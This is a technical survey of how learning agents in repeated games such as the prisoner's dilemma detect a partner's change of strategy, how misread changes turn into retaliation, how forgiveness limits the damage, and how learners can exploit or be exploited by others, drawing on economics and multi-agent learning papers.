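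The Bayesian approach, which Shiryaev developed, calculates the probability that the change has already happened. The agent must start with an estimate of how often partners change. Suppose it expects a 1% chance each round that its partner's cooperation rate will fall from 95% to 50%. After a long run of cooperation, the probability that the partner has changed settles at about 1%. One defection raises it to 18%, a second in a row to 70%, and a third to 96%. If the partner goes back to cooperating after the first defection, the probability falls to 11% after one round and 6% after two. An agent that is unsure of the new rate can average over several possible rates, weighted by how plausible it finds them. A probability is more useful than an alarm because the agent can weigh it against the consequences of being wrong.

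Not knowing the old behaviour can be worse. Suppose a partner defects 5% of the time but happened to defect only once in the first 40 rounds, so the agent estimates the rate at 2.5%. With the same threshold, three defections within any six rounds now set off the alarm, whereas the correct rate would require three in a row or four in seven. Such underestimates are common, because this partner has about a 40% chance of defecting at most once in 40 rounds. For this case, Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, reverses Lorden's problem by fixing the acceptable delay for a particular new behaviour and then trying to make false alarms as rare as possible.

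Sometimes the agent has no probabilities to work with and can only watch its own rewards. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested this with two simulated agents, a speaker that names a target and a listener that moves towards it. After 20,000 episodes of training, the experimenters changed which target earned the reward. They compared three detectors, each of which tested whether recent rewards had a different distribution from earlier ones:

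| Detector's input | Average delay (episodes) | Alarms before the change | Repeat alarms after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 18,424 (found the change in 1 run of 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed rewards | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| Variability of smoothed rewards | 251 | 11 | 11 |

Of the three detectors, only the third, which the paper proposes, is usable. The exact numbers mean little because there were only three runs per scenario and the delays varied a lot between them. The experimenters also changed the task rather than a partner's policy. But both agents were learning throughout, so some of the 298 "false" alarms may have marked real changes in their behaviour. Counting those alarms as errors assumes that changes from ordinary learning aren't worth reporting.

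### When the agent reacts to its own alarms

The standard theory of change detection covers observations only up to the first alarm. This fits a factory, where an alarm stops the machine and ends the problem. An agent in a repeated game has to keep playing after an alarm, and its next actions affect the data.

Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat but defects by mistake in 5% of the rounds in which it means to cooperate. The agent's detector treats the partner's moves as independent of the agent's. After a false alarm, the agent resets the detector's total to zero and punishes the partner by defecting for three rounds. The partner copies all three defections, which is enough to trigger another alarm. The partner's policy hasn't changed, but the second alarm appears to confirm the first.

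The agent can avoid this by scoring each of its partner's moves according to how likely it was given everything that happened before. Tit-for-tat is expected to defect after the agent defects, so the copied defections are not evidence of change. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that Lai extended the theory to such cases in 1998. The mean time to a false alarm is still at least $e^h$, and under certain conditions the delay has the same form as before. In practice, though, an agent that has always cooperated has never seen how its partner reacts to defection, so it doesn't know which reaction to treat as normal.

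The partner can also react to the agent, and a hostile one might wait to switch until the change would be hardest to detect. Lorden's worst-case measure of delay already covers this. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, Moustakides later showed that this measure is exactly the delay an adversary can achieve if it sees every observation and chooses when to make the change.

The guarantee doesn't cover an adversary that also designs its new behaviour around the detector. In the example with scores of −0.64 and +2.30, a partner that defects once every five rounds never takes the total above 2.30, so the detector never catches it. With scores designed for a fall to 85%, the detector would catch this partner at its tenth defection, in round 46. But a partner that knew those scores could still avoid detection by defecting once every eleven rounds.

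A detector can also show only when behaviour changed, not why. Exploration, learning drift and a strategic switch can all produce the same moves and therefore the same scores, in which case no threshold can separate them. Until the observing agent has other evidence, it needs a response that makes sense whatever the cause.

### Starting again after a switch

One such response is to throw away the old model and learn from scratch. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well this can work in a difficult setting. A Markov game has several situations, or states, and the players' moves determine both the rewards and the next state. The learner plays $K$ episodes against an opponent that can change its policy between episodes. The learner sees its own rewards but not the opponent's moves, so it can't score those moves as CUSUM does.

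The algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of the reward it should receive and adds up the shortfall, with an allowance for chance. Against an opponent with a fixed policy, this sum stays below a known limit with high probability. If it exceeds the limit, the opponent has almost certainly changed policy at least once, and the algorithm restarts. After four restarts, it tries a version that updates its own policy more often, which suits an opponent that changes constantly. If that version also fails, the algorithm returns to the first one and allows 16 restarts, and so on.

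The paper measures success by a form of regret. The benchmark is what the learner could have guaranteed itself if, in every state, the opponent had been limited to the policies it actually used. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the total regret is at most

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{K} + (CK)^{1/3},\; \sqrt{LK}\right\}$$

where $L$ is the number of policy switches plus one. $C$ adds up how far the opponent's policy in each episode is from a single reference policy, the mixture of its own policies that is hardest on the learner. Over 10,000 episodes, the formula gives 100 for an opponent that never changes and 200 for one that switches three times. An opponent that changes slightly in every episode makes $L$ enormous, but $C$ can still be small if it stays close to the reference policy. If $C$ is 100, the formula again gives 200. In the worst case, where $C$ is about as large as $K$,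 regret grows as $K^{2/3}$, so the average regret per episode still shrinks towards zero.

An earlier algorithm by Wei and Luo already achieved $\sqrt{LK}$ under a stricter measure of regret. The advance is a single algorithm that achieves the better of the two bounds without knowing $L$ or $C$ beforehand. The main theorem assumes that the opponent's policies don't depend on what the learner has done, and an appendix gives similar results for opponents that adapt.

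Even for those opponents, the benchmark treats the policies they used as fixed and doesn't account for how those policies would have differed if the learner had treated them differently. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round per episode, an agent that always defects has zero regret by this measure, because defection earns more than cooperation against every policy the partner used. This holds even if the partner would have cooperated throughout with a more patient agent.

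## How a misread change turns into lasting retaliation

An agent that decides its partner has changed then has to choose how to respond. If it retaliates, its own behaviour changes, and the partner has to explain that change. The damage from a false alarm depends mostly on how the two respond to each other afterwards.

The harshest response is the grim trigger, a strategy of defecting forever after a single defection. If both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma use it and each defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, the chance that at least one of them does so in any given round is about 2%. Cooperation therefore lasts about 50 rounds on average, and half of such pairs have stopped cooperating by round 35.

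### Two tit-for-tat players

A single mistake can start lasting retaliation even under tit-for-tat, which looks much safer because it answers each defection with only one of its own. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating when B defects by mistake. In the next round, A copies the defection while B copies A's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is as likely to leave both players defecting as to restore cooperation, and if both defect, they keep defecting until the next mistake.

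In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four possible outcomes. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. This average is the same for any error rate above zero. If each player makes a mistake once in 1,000 rounds instead of once in 100, the first mistake takes ten times as long to occur, but the retaliation that follows also lasts ten times as long. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) states that the performance of tit-for-tat "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels".

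The calculation assumes that mistakes turn defection into cooperation as often as the reverse. Random exploration produces mistakes of both kinds equally often, so a learner that picks a random action in 5% of rounds has an effective error rate of 2.5%. If mistakes only turned cooperation into defection, the players could never leave joint defection, and their average payoff would fall to 1.

### Punishing without suspecting anyone

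Retaliation after a bad signal isn't always an error of judgement. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that keep prices high by restricting output. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price means that another firm overproduced or that demand was weak.

The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all switch to the output they would choose if they ignored the future, and they return to restricted output after a fixed time. A firm's total expected profit is

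$$V = \frac{\pi_N - \pi_W}{1 - \beta + (\beta - \beta^T)F} + \frac{\pi_W}{1 - \beta}$$

where $\pi_N$ is its expected profit per period in normal times, $\pi_W$ is its profit per period in a price war, $\beta$ is the discount factor applied to each later period, and $F$ is the probability that a normal period's price falls below the trigger. A price war lasts $T-1$ periods. A firm that overproduces raises its own $\pi_N$, but it also raises $F$. In equilibrium the two effects cancel for a small increase in output, so no firm gains by cheating. Price wars still happen whenever demand is weak enough.

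Every firm in the model can work out that no other firm has cheated, but each joins the price war anyway because a firm that held back while the others produced more would lose money. The price wars also preserve the incentive to cooperate the rest of the time. If the firms trusted each other and agreed to overlook a low price, overproducing would become profitable, and they could no longer trust each other not to do it.

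The same logic works in the prisoner's dilemma if the players see a shared signal instead of each other's moves. Suppose the signal is bad in 2.5% of rounds when both cooperate and in 60% when one defects, and each bad signal leads to two rounds of joint defection. A player who always cooperates outside these punishment rounds averages 2.90 points per round, while one who always defects averages 2.82. With only one round of punishment, the cooperator would average 2.95 but the defector would average 3.50, so cooperation would collapse.

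In Green and Porter's numerical example, the price has a one-in-40 chance each week of falling below the trigger, which starts a ten-week price war. The firms therefore spend a fifth of their time in price wars that nobody provoked. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. In an earlier model by James Friedman, any price drop would have led to permanent punishment, but the punishment never had to start because there was no uncertainty about demand.

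Their model requires an industry that is stable over time, because firms must have accurate expectations of each other. A learner breaks this condition. In the prisoner's dilemma example, a partner that explores by defecting in 20% of normal rounds would raise the rate of bad signals from 2.5% to 14%. The players would then spend about 22% of their rounds in punishment instead of 5%. If the learner doesn't know the rule, it may not connect the punishment with its exploration.

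### Reviewing a longer record

A player can make false alarms rarer by judging many rounds together. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, analysed an employer who sees whether a worker's task succeeds in each period but not how hard the worker tried. The employer pays a constant wage for $R$ periods and then counts the successes, $S_R$. The worker passes the review if

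$$S_R \geq R\hat{a} - B, \qquad B = bR^{\rho}, \quad \tfrac{1}{2} < \rho < 1$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the probability of success with the agreed effort, $B$ is a margin for bad luck, and $b$ and $\rho$ are constants that set its size. If the worker fails, both sides revert to their short-run behaviour for a penalty phase before the next review begins.

The probability that an honest worker fails a review is at most $\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})/(b^2R^{2\rho-1})$, which goes to zero as the review length $R$ grows. Suppose an agent reviews a partner that cooperates in 95% of rounds, and each review covers 100 rounds with a margin of 6 defections. The partner passes with up to 11 defections and fails about once in 230 reviews. A partner that defected in 20% of rounds would fail nearly 99% of the time. With $\rho = 3/4$, a review sixteen times as long has a margin eight times as large, so it permits half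 as many extra defections per 100 rounds while producing far fewer false alarms.

Radner proved that if both sides are patient enough, such reviews can bring them as close as they like to the best joint outcome. The worker holds the employer to the arrangement by threatening to revert to short-run behaviour. During a review, however, the worker has no reason to keep trying once the quota has been met or is out of reach. Radner suggested paying a bonus for successes above the quota and making the penalty longer for larger shortfalls.

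Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, found that, under a technical condition on the signals, strategies that use long reviews improve only slightly on those that respond to public signals as they arrive. As the players become more patient, the remaining inefficiency shrinks at the same rate under both.

A review can also misjudge a partner that is improving. If the partner defects in 20% of the first 50 rounds and 5% of the next 50, it will probably fail the 100-round review, even though it now behaves as the agent wanted. Radner's analysis depends on luck being independent between periods and always following the same distribution. That assumption holds for exploration at a constant rate but not for learning drift.

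### How much to forgive

Feuds between tit-for-tat players continue because each side always answers the last defection. Molander showed that some unconditional generosity solves this without exposing a player to exploitation. Generous tit-for-tat copies cooperation as usual, but forgives a defection with probability $g$. The most it can safely forgive is

$$g = \min\left\{1 - \frac{T-R}{R-S},\; \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\}$$

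With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so the player can forgive one defection in three. A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points immediately, but loses 3 points in the next round if the generous player retaliates, which happens with probability $1-g$. The defection brings no net gain as long as $3(1-g)$ is at least 2, so $g$ can be at most 1/3. The limit of 1/2 comes from a partner that defects in every round. It averages $1 + 4g$ points, which is no more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation as long as $g$ is at most 1/2. Both limits assume that the partner values later rounds as much as the current one. If it values them less, $g$ has to be lower.

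Between two generous players, a single mistake leads to two more defections on average before one of them forgives. Contrite tit-for-tat recovers even faster by keeping track of who was at fault. A player who defects without justification keeps cooperating through one round of retaliation, and the other player then cooperates again. Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. When one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, get 1 point each, and go back to cooperating.

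| Strategy | Long-run average for two such players, 1% errors | Average for a constant defector against it, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.03 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, $g$ = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 3 |

All three repairs recover nearly everything that tit-for-tat loses to errors, but a player who always defects against win-stay lose-shift earns as much as one who cooperates with it. Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared the same three approaches and found that generosity works very well against players who haven't adapted to noise. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber report that successful human players are often lenient too.

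Contrition has the best figures in the table, but it requires both players to agree on which defection was the mistake. An exploring learner has an advantage because it can identify which of its moves were exploratory. It could accept the retaliation that follows, as long as its learning rule didn't treat that retaliation as evidence against cooperating.

### When punishment teaches defection

The repairs were designed for mistakes that leave the players' strategies unchanged. But a learner updates its strategy based on what happens after its mistake, which can make a temporary feud permanent.

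Suppose the same simple learner, which moves its estimate for an action a tenth of the way towards each new payoff, starts with estimates of 3 for cooperation and 1 for defection, but this time its partner plays tit-for-tat. An exploratory defection earns the learner 5 points. In the next round it goes back to cooperating just as the partner retaliates, and it gets 0. The learner records the 5 under defection and the 0 under cooperation, so the retaliation lowers its estimate for cooperation rather than its estimate for defection.

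After the sixth exploratory defection, the estimate for defection is 2.87. The retaliation then lowers the estimate for cooperation to 2.70, and the learner starts to prefer defection. It defects until the falling payoffs make cooperation look better, tries cooperating once, and meets retaliation for its latest defection. Each attempt cuts the estimate for cooperation by another 10%. Without further exploration, the estimate for cooperation falls below 1 after about 100 rounds. The learner then defects permanently, because even constant joint defection looks better than cooperating.

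A more forgiving partner would punish fewer of the learner's attempts to cooperate, but a learner can also learn to exploit forgiveness. With a partner that never retaliates, this learner would start to prefer defection after its seventh exploratory defection, as in the earlier example. A more reliable fix is to have the learner look further ahead, so that it can connect the punishment with its cause. Against tit-for-tat, defecting and then cooperating earns 5 points over two rounds, compared with 6 for cooperating twice.

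When both players learn, cooperation can break down even if neither makes a mistake in carrying out its moves. In *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players*, Taiji and Ikegami simulated players that each trained a small neural network to predict the other's moves and then planned ten moves ahead. Against a fixed tit-for-tat player, this learner cooperated for at least 100 games. When two learners met, each started by modelling the other as a tit-for-tat player, but small training errors soon changed these models. Each player then acted on its changed model, which altered the behaviour the other was learning to predict. In the published example, both ended up defecting permanently after 210 games. Players with smaller networks did so after 90, because those networks settled more easily on a simple model in which the other player always defects.

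Learners don't always end up in lasting retaliation. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011), two players repeatedly play ten-round matches, and for each match they choose between always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat. Each player observes a sample of the other's choices, works out what each strategy would have earned against them, and shifts towards the more successful ones. Older results gradually lose weight.

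With very large samples and a suitable rate of forgetting, the players' choices spiral towards a stable mixture of the three strategies. With small samples, chance errors in the estimates keep pushing the players away from that mixture, producing a lasting cycle between cooperation and defection. The size of the swings is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of choices in each sample, so a sample 100 times as large makes the swings ten times smaller. On average the players stay close to tit-for-tat and rarely choose constant defection. A player who sees only the downward part of a cycle could easily mistake it for betrayal, even though the other side is just responding to a misleading sample.

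### Two agents that infer each other's intentions

An agent might avoid these feuds by asking what its partner meant to do. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent for the prisoner's dilemma that treats each observed move as a noisy sign of an intention. Random errors reverse each player's intended move with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, which the agent knows. It learns by counting how its partner's intentions follow from earlier rounds. If $p$ is its estimate of the probability that the partner means to cooperate after a round of joint cooperation, then the probability that an observed defection was a mistake is

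$$\frac{\varepsilon p}{\varepsilon p + (1-\varepsilon)(1-p)}$$

A defection is more likely to be a mistake than deliberate only when $p > 1 - \varepsilon$. With 10% noise, the agents had learned a $p$ of 0.907 by round 500, so a defection was slightly more likely to be a mistake. With 15% noise, $p$ was 0.761 and the probability of a mistake was 36%.

Mahadew and Shock ran each condition with 30 random seeds for 5,000 steps. When two of these agents played each other, they both cooperated in 80% of rounds with 5% noise, 60% with 10% noise and 25% with 15% noise. Noise alone explains little of the drop from 60% to 25%, because two players who always meant to cooperate would still both do so in 81% of rounds at 10% noise and 72% at 15%.

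The collapse reinforces itself. When one agent mistakes an error for hostility, it retaliates on purpose. The other agent correctly recognises the retaliation as deliberate and retaliates in turn. Both add the exchange to their counts, which lowers $p$ and makes the next mistake harder to forgive. Although the original suspicion was wrong, acting on it creates real hostility. Once that happens, inferring the partner's current intentions more accurately doesn't help, because the partner does intend to defect.

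The contrast with fixed opponents is real but less stark than Mahadew and Shock suggest. They write that this sharp transition is "entirely absent against fixed opponents", and the agent's score against tit-for-tat did decline gradually. But in the shorter runs they used to choose the agents' settings, cooperation with tit-for-tat also fell steeply, from 63% at 10% noise to 38% at 15%. Cooperation between two of the agents fell from 74% to 37% in the same kind of run. The average score dropped by 0.4 points a round between two agents and by 0.2 with tit-for-tat.

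The learning schedule also made a large difference in the tuning runs. At 10% noise, two agents that planned five steps ahead cooperated in 74% of rounds if they updated their models every 50 steps, but in only 17% if they updated every 5. Frequent updates make each agent react more to chance events, and its partner then reacts to those reactions. Against tit-for-tat, plan length mattered more. Without noise, agents that planned only one step ahead never achieved joint cooperation, while those that planned three steps ahead achieved it in up to 96% of rounds.

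These experiments model errors in carrying out a move, not learning. Exploration at a constant, known rate is similar to these errors. Learning drift is different, because a learner that has come to prefer defection intends to defect. An agent that infers intentions would be right to infer this one, but wrong to assume that it is permanent.

The feedback between the two agents carries over more directly. Each agent's counting method assumes its partner's policy is fixed, but both policies change in response to each other. Mahadew and Shock suggest that forgetting old observations or detecting change-points could let trust recover after a burst of retaliation, but they did not test either.

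## When a learner's adaptation really is defection

Some suspicions of betrayal are correct. A learner can exploit its partner without any hostile aim, because doing so raises its score, and the partner loses as many points as it would to a deliberate cheat.

### Profiting from a forgiving partner

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a generous tit-for-tat player can safely forgive up to one defection in three. Suppose it forgives a larger share, $g$, and its co-player is a Q-learner that remembers its own last move and values later rounds almost as much as the current one. The generous player's policy is fixed, so the learner's estimates can converge to the true values.

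The learner has three long-run patterns to compare. Constant cooperation earns 3 points a round, and constant defection earns $1 + 4g$. The third pattern is to defect every second round. Each defection earns 5, because the partner has just seen the learner cooperate, and each cooperative round earns $3g$ on average, so the pattern averages $(5 + 3g)/2$ a round.

| Partner forgives | Learner always cooperates | Learner defects every second round | Learner always defects | Partner's payoff against the learner's best pattern |
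|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 2.80 | 1.80 | 3 |
| 40% | 3 | 3.10 | 2.60 | 2.10 |
| 55% | 3 | 3.33 | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| 70% | 3 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 0.30 |

Constant defection becomes the learner's best pattern once $g$ passes 3/5. At 40% forgiveness, the learner gains only 0.1 points a round by alternating, while its partner loses 0.9. The learner's objective doesn't refer to the partner, but the partner would be wrong to attribute these defections to exploration, because they won't stop.

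Even a learning rule designed for the common good can exploit someone. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) studied a rule that leads players to the highest total payoff if they all follow it, although each sees only its own actions and payoffs. A "content" player nearly always repeats its usual action, while a "discontent" one picks at random. High payoffs make contentment more likely. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player following this rule ends up defecting against a partner who cooperates unconditionally. Because the partner never reacts, the learner sees no sign that defecting does any harm.

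### A second game between learning rules

Whoever deploys a learner chooses its objective, how fast it updates and how far ahead it looks. These choices affect what the co-players learn, so the deployers are also playing a game, often called a meta-game, in which the strategies are learning rules. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which firms' pricing algorithms always end up at the competitive price, but each firm picks its algorithm's learning rate to maximise profit before prices get there.

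A move in this second game can be as small as changing one number. Under Shah and Marden's rule, a player can change one number in its own copy and make the group's learning count that player's payoff twice. With the usual payoffs, joint cooperation then scores 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, while the outcome in which this player defects and the other cooperates scores 2 × 5 + 0 = 10. In the long run, when experiments are rare, the altered player nearly always defects, while the other, still following the original rule, nearly always cooperates. Shah and Marden prove that for any rule that uses only a player's own actions and payoffs and leads to the highest total payoff, there is some game in which a player gains by switching to a different rule.

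Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed learning equilibrium for this situation. Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* that the learning rules themselves must be in equilibrium, so that no player can gain by abandoning its rule while the others keep theirs. According to *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (2012), Brafman and Tennenholtz's 2004 work also required that any departure soon stop benefiting the player who makes it, which matters to players who won't wait for the long run.

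Bajaj and colleagues measure the temptation to depart from a rule as the most a player could earn by abandoning it divided by what the player earns by following it. Across games, this ratio has no upper limit for fictitious play or for regret matching, which favours actions that would have earned the player more in the past. They repair both rules by adding a punishment. Each player follows the rule until the other departs from it, then switches permanently to the strategy that keeps the other's payoff as low as possible. A player gains nothing by departing if it earns no more under punishment than it would have by following the rule.

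This is the grim trigger applied to learning rules, and accidental departures set it off as well as deliberate ones. It also requires each player to see all of the other's actions and payoffs. Bajaj and colleagues show that without such monitoring, in some games no learning rule keeps the temptation within any fixed limit.

### How to exploit a no-regret learner

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret shrinks to zero over time. Such a learner can still be exploited, because regret takes the opponent's moves as given, and the opponent may have chosen them knowing how the learner would respond.

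Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* how much such an opponent, the optimiser, can earn. They compared this with the Stackelberg value, which the optimiser would get by publicly committing to one fixed mixture of actions and letting the learner choose its best response. The optimiser can get at least about this much per round against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

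The optimiser can sometimes do far better. In this version of their example, the first number in each cell is the optimiser's payoff and the second is the learner's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. But suppose the learner always plays the action with the best total so far, and the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, whose total grows to 50. Left keeps its lead for about 50 rounds after the switch. After that, Right has the best total, because Middle has not yet made up for its 500 losses under Top, and the learner plays Right until the end. The optimiser gets 2 points in each of those roughly 450 rounds, for a total of about 900.

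The learner finishes with about 0 points, the same as if it had played only Middle or only Right, so it has essentially no regret. But it does have swap regret, the amount it could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. It would have earned about 450 more points if it had played Middle in every round where it played Right.

Deng and colleagues show that in some games an optimiser can make this kind of gain against any "mean-based" learner. These learners, which include several standard algorithms, rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. The optimiser can't beat the Stackelberg value by a lasting amount per round if the learner has no swap regret, if the learner has only two actions, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

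The two-action case covers the prisoner's dilemma, but this should do little to reassure a cooperative partner, because a no-regret learner avoids exploitation there only by defecting almost all the time.

Later work supports minimising swap regret as a defence when one learner faces one optimiser. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) reports that no algorithm can match a swap-regret-minimising one in the long run against every optimiser and beat it against at least one. But *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that this protection can take a very long time to take effect. It can also fail when there are several learners. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two learners each want to match the optimiser's choice of 0 or 1, and the optimiser wants them to differ from each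 other. By alternating between 0 and 1, the optimiser can keep both learners choosing nearly at random, so they disagree about half the time. If it had used a fixed mixture that favoured one number, both would have learned to choose that number. The optimiser manipulates the pair even though neither learner has swap regret.

### Who loses from the adaptation

A user can also exploit others by misinforming their own learning agent. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied users who each report their private goals or costs to a no-regret agent that plays for them. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. On a scale where each firm earns 100 when both report their true costs, a firm that alone understates its costs by a quarter earns 112.5. Its agent overproduces, the rival's agent learns to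 cut back, and the rival's profit falls to 56. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, where the firms choose what costs to report, both understate their costs by a fifth and each earns 72.

The users therefore face something like a prisoner's dilemma, even though both agents are trying to maximise profits as instructed. Honest reporting is an equilibrium in this kind of market only if both firms have zero costs or at least one would produce nothing anyway. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, however, both users do better by misreporting than by being honest, so a false report doesn't always harm the other user.

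The victim can also be someone outside the game. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) models two sellers of the same good. The cheaper seller gets the whole market, so competition should push prices close to the production cost of zero. One seller deploys a no-regret learner, and the other then looks for a profitable response. Suppose the second seller picks a random price between 0 and 1, the most that buyers will pay. A learner charging $p$ makes the sale with probability $1 - p$, so it does best to charge 1/2. It then earns an average of 1/4 a round and the random seller earns 1/8, so buyers pay an average of 3/8. If the second seller draws its prices from a better fixed distribution, the average price reaches about 0.74 in the paper's numerical results.

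The second seller's prices don't depend on anything the learner does, so they can't serve as a threat. If the learner also has no swap regret, the second seller can choose a fixed distribution of prices such that neither seller would gain much by changing its algorithm. The high prices depend on this difference between the sellers. If both use mean-based no-regret learners, or both have no swap regret, prices become competitive. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that the second seller is implicitly cooperating with the learner rather than exploiting it, though buyers pay more as a result.

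Learning selfishly can also hurt the selfish learner. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated players who repeatedly try small changes to their strategies. A selfish learner keeps a change if it raises its own payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection.

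The alternative rule aims for a higher total payoff when the players are doing about equally well, and for more equal payoffs when they aren't. If even one player used it, most pairs ended up cooperating. The researchers then let the more successful learning rules spread through a population. Selfish learning won when players judged a rule after fewer than about 20 learning steps, but the fairer rule took over when they waited for 60 or more. In some other games, where selfish pairs reach the highest total payoff, selfish learning can survive however long players wait. The comparison also assumes players can calculate exactly how each change would affect both players' payoffs, which real partners seldom can do.

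### Three tests of defection

Betrayal implies an intent to gain at the other player's expense. The best argument for judging by intent is that it predicts later behavior. A player who means to exploit its partner will look for another way when one stops working, whereas a learner that stumbled on a profitable pattern may abandon it. American antitrust law applies a similar test, since courts have read the Sherman Act as requiring an express agreement between firms, shown by overt communication, according to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues. The weakness of judging by intent is that designers can avoid blame by never asking what their learners will do.

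Judging by foreseeable effects removes that advantage. A designer can simulate a learner before deploying it, while the partner learns about the effects only by suffering them. But some harm from exploration is foreseeable too, so the test must specify how much harm is acceptable.

Prediction can also be hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that no efficient method can reliably find a nearly optimal way to exploit a mean-based learner in general games, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding one is easy in zero-sum games. The hardness result concerns the worst cases, in games that grow with the number of rounds. A designer also doesn't need the best possible exploit to see that a learner will exploit someone. Comparing three averages is enough to see that it will exploit the forgiving partner.

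The remaining test is whether someone has chosen a rule that profits at a co-player's expense. An outsider may be able to check this without knowing what anyone intended or expected. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops a related approach for markets, in which sellers' algorithms would have to pass a statistical test for low swap regret on their pricing data. This standard makes sense for a regulator who wants sellers to compete, but it's the wrong one for partners who want to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection would pass the test, while steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner would fail.

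| Case | Intended harm? | Foreseeable harm? | Rule profits at the co-player's expense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner explores at a low, known rate | No | Yes, but small | Not as its settled behaviour |
| Learner alternates against a partner that forgives 40% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rule for the common good meets an unconditional cooperator | No | Only with some analysis | Yes |
| Firm understates its costs to its own agent | Yes, as a means to profit | Yes | Yes |
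| Two selfish learners end up defecting | No | Yes | No, both lose |

The choice rule seems the best guide to whether a partner needs protection, because it identifies lasting losses whatever their cause. Intent matters more for deciding whether to trust the same player again.

### What retaliation can achieve

Retaliation can change what a learner does even if nobody deserves blame. Suppose the generous player lowers its forgiveness from 40% to 20%. Alternating now earns the learner 2.80 points a round, down from 3.10. Cooperating earns it 3, so it has a reason to go back. The generous player doesn't have to decide what the learner intended. This works only if the learner is still updating and looks far enough ahead to connect its defections with the response. A learner that considers only immediate payoffs can instead learn to give up on cooperation. Some researchers train agents to steer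 another player's learning.

If the policy is no longer learning, retaliation can work only by influencing the people who might replace the policy. To deter a designer, the penalty must fall on the designer and be predictable before the designer chooses a rule. A penalty for foreseeable harm also gives designers a reason to test their learners, whereas a penalty only for intended harm gives them a reason to avoid testing.

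Deterrence also depends on recognising the offence. In Kolumbus and Nisan's market, the rival's agent responds to the misreport by producing less, which rewards the firm that misreported. The rival's owner could retaliate by understating its own costs, but it sees only that the other firm is producing more than before, which would also happen if that firm's costs had really fallen.

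## Simulated agents that detect a switch of strategy

Since 2014, researchers have built agents that watch for another player's switch of strategy and have tested them in simulated games. Simulation suits the problem because the experimenter decides when the switch happens and can count how many rounds the agent takes to react. Experimenters have usually tested a jump from one fixed strategy to another.

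### Comparing an old model with a new one

*An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2016) describes an early example, MDP-CL. The agent models its opponent as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability that each of the agent's actions leads from one situation to another. In the prisoner's dilemma, a situation is the two players' last moves. The agent plays at random for $w$ rounds, builds its model and then plays the best response to it. Every $w$ rounds it builds a new model and measures the distance between that model and the first. If the distance exceeds a threshold $\kappa$, the agent concludes that the opponent has switched strategy, discards both models and goes back to random play.

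MDP-CL can miss a switch when the agent's own behaviour hides it. Suppose the opponent always defects, a strategy known as Bully, and the agent has learned to defect in return. If the opponent then switches to tit-for-tat, it copies the agent's defections, so the agent sees what it saw before. Both keep defecting, even though the opponent would now return cooperation. Researchers call this shadowing, and their remedy, drift exploration, is for the agent to keep trying other actions after its model seems complete.

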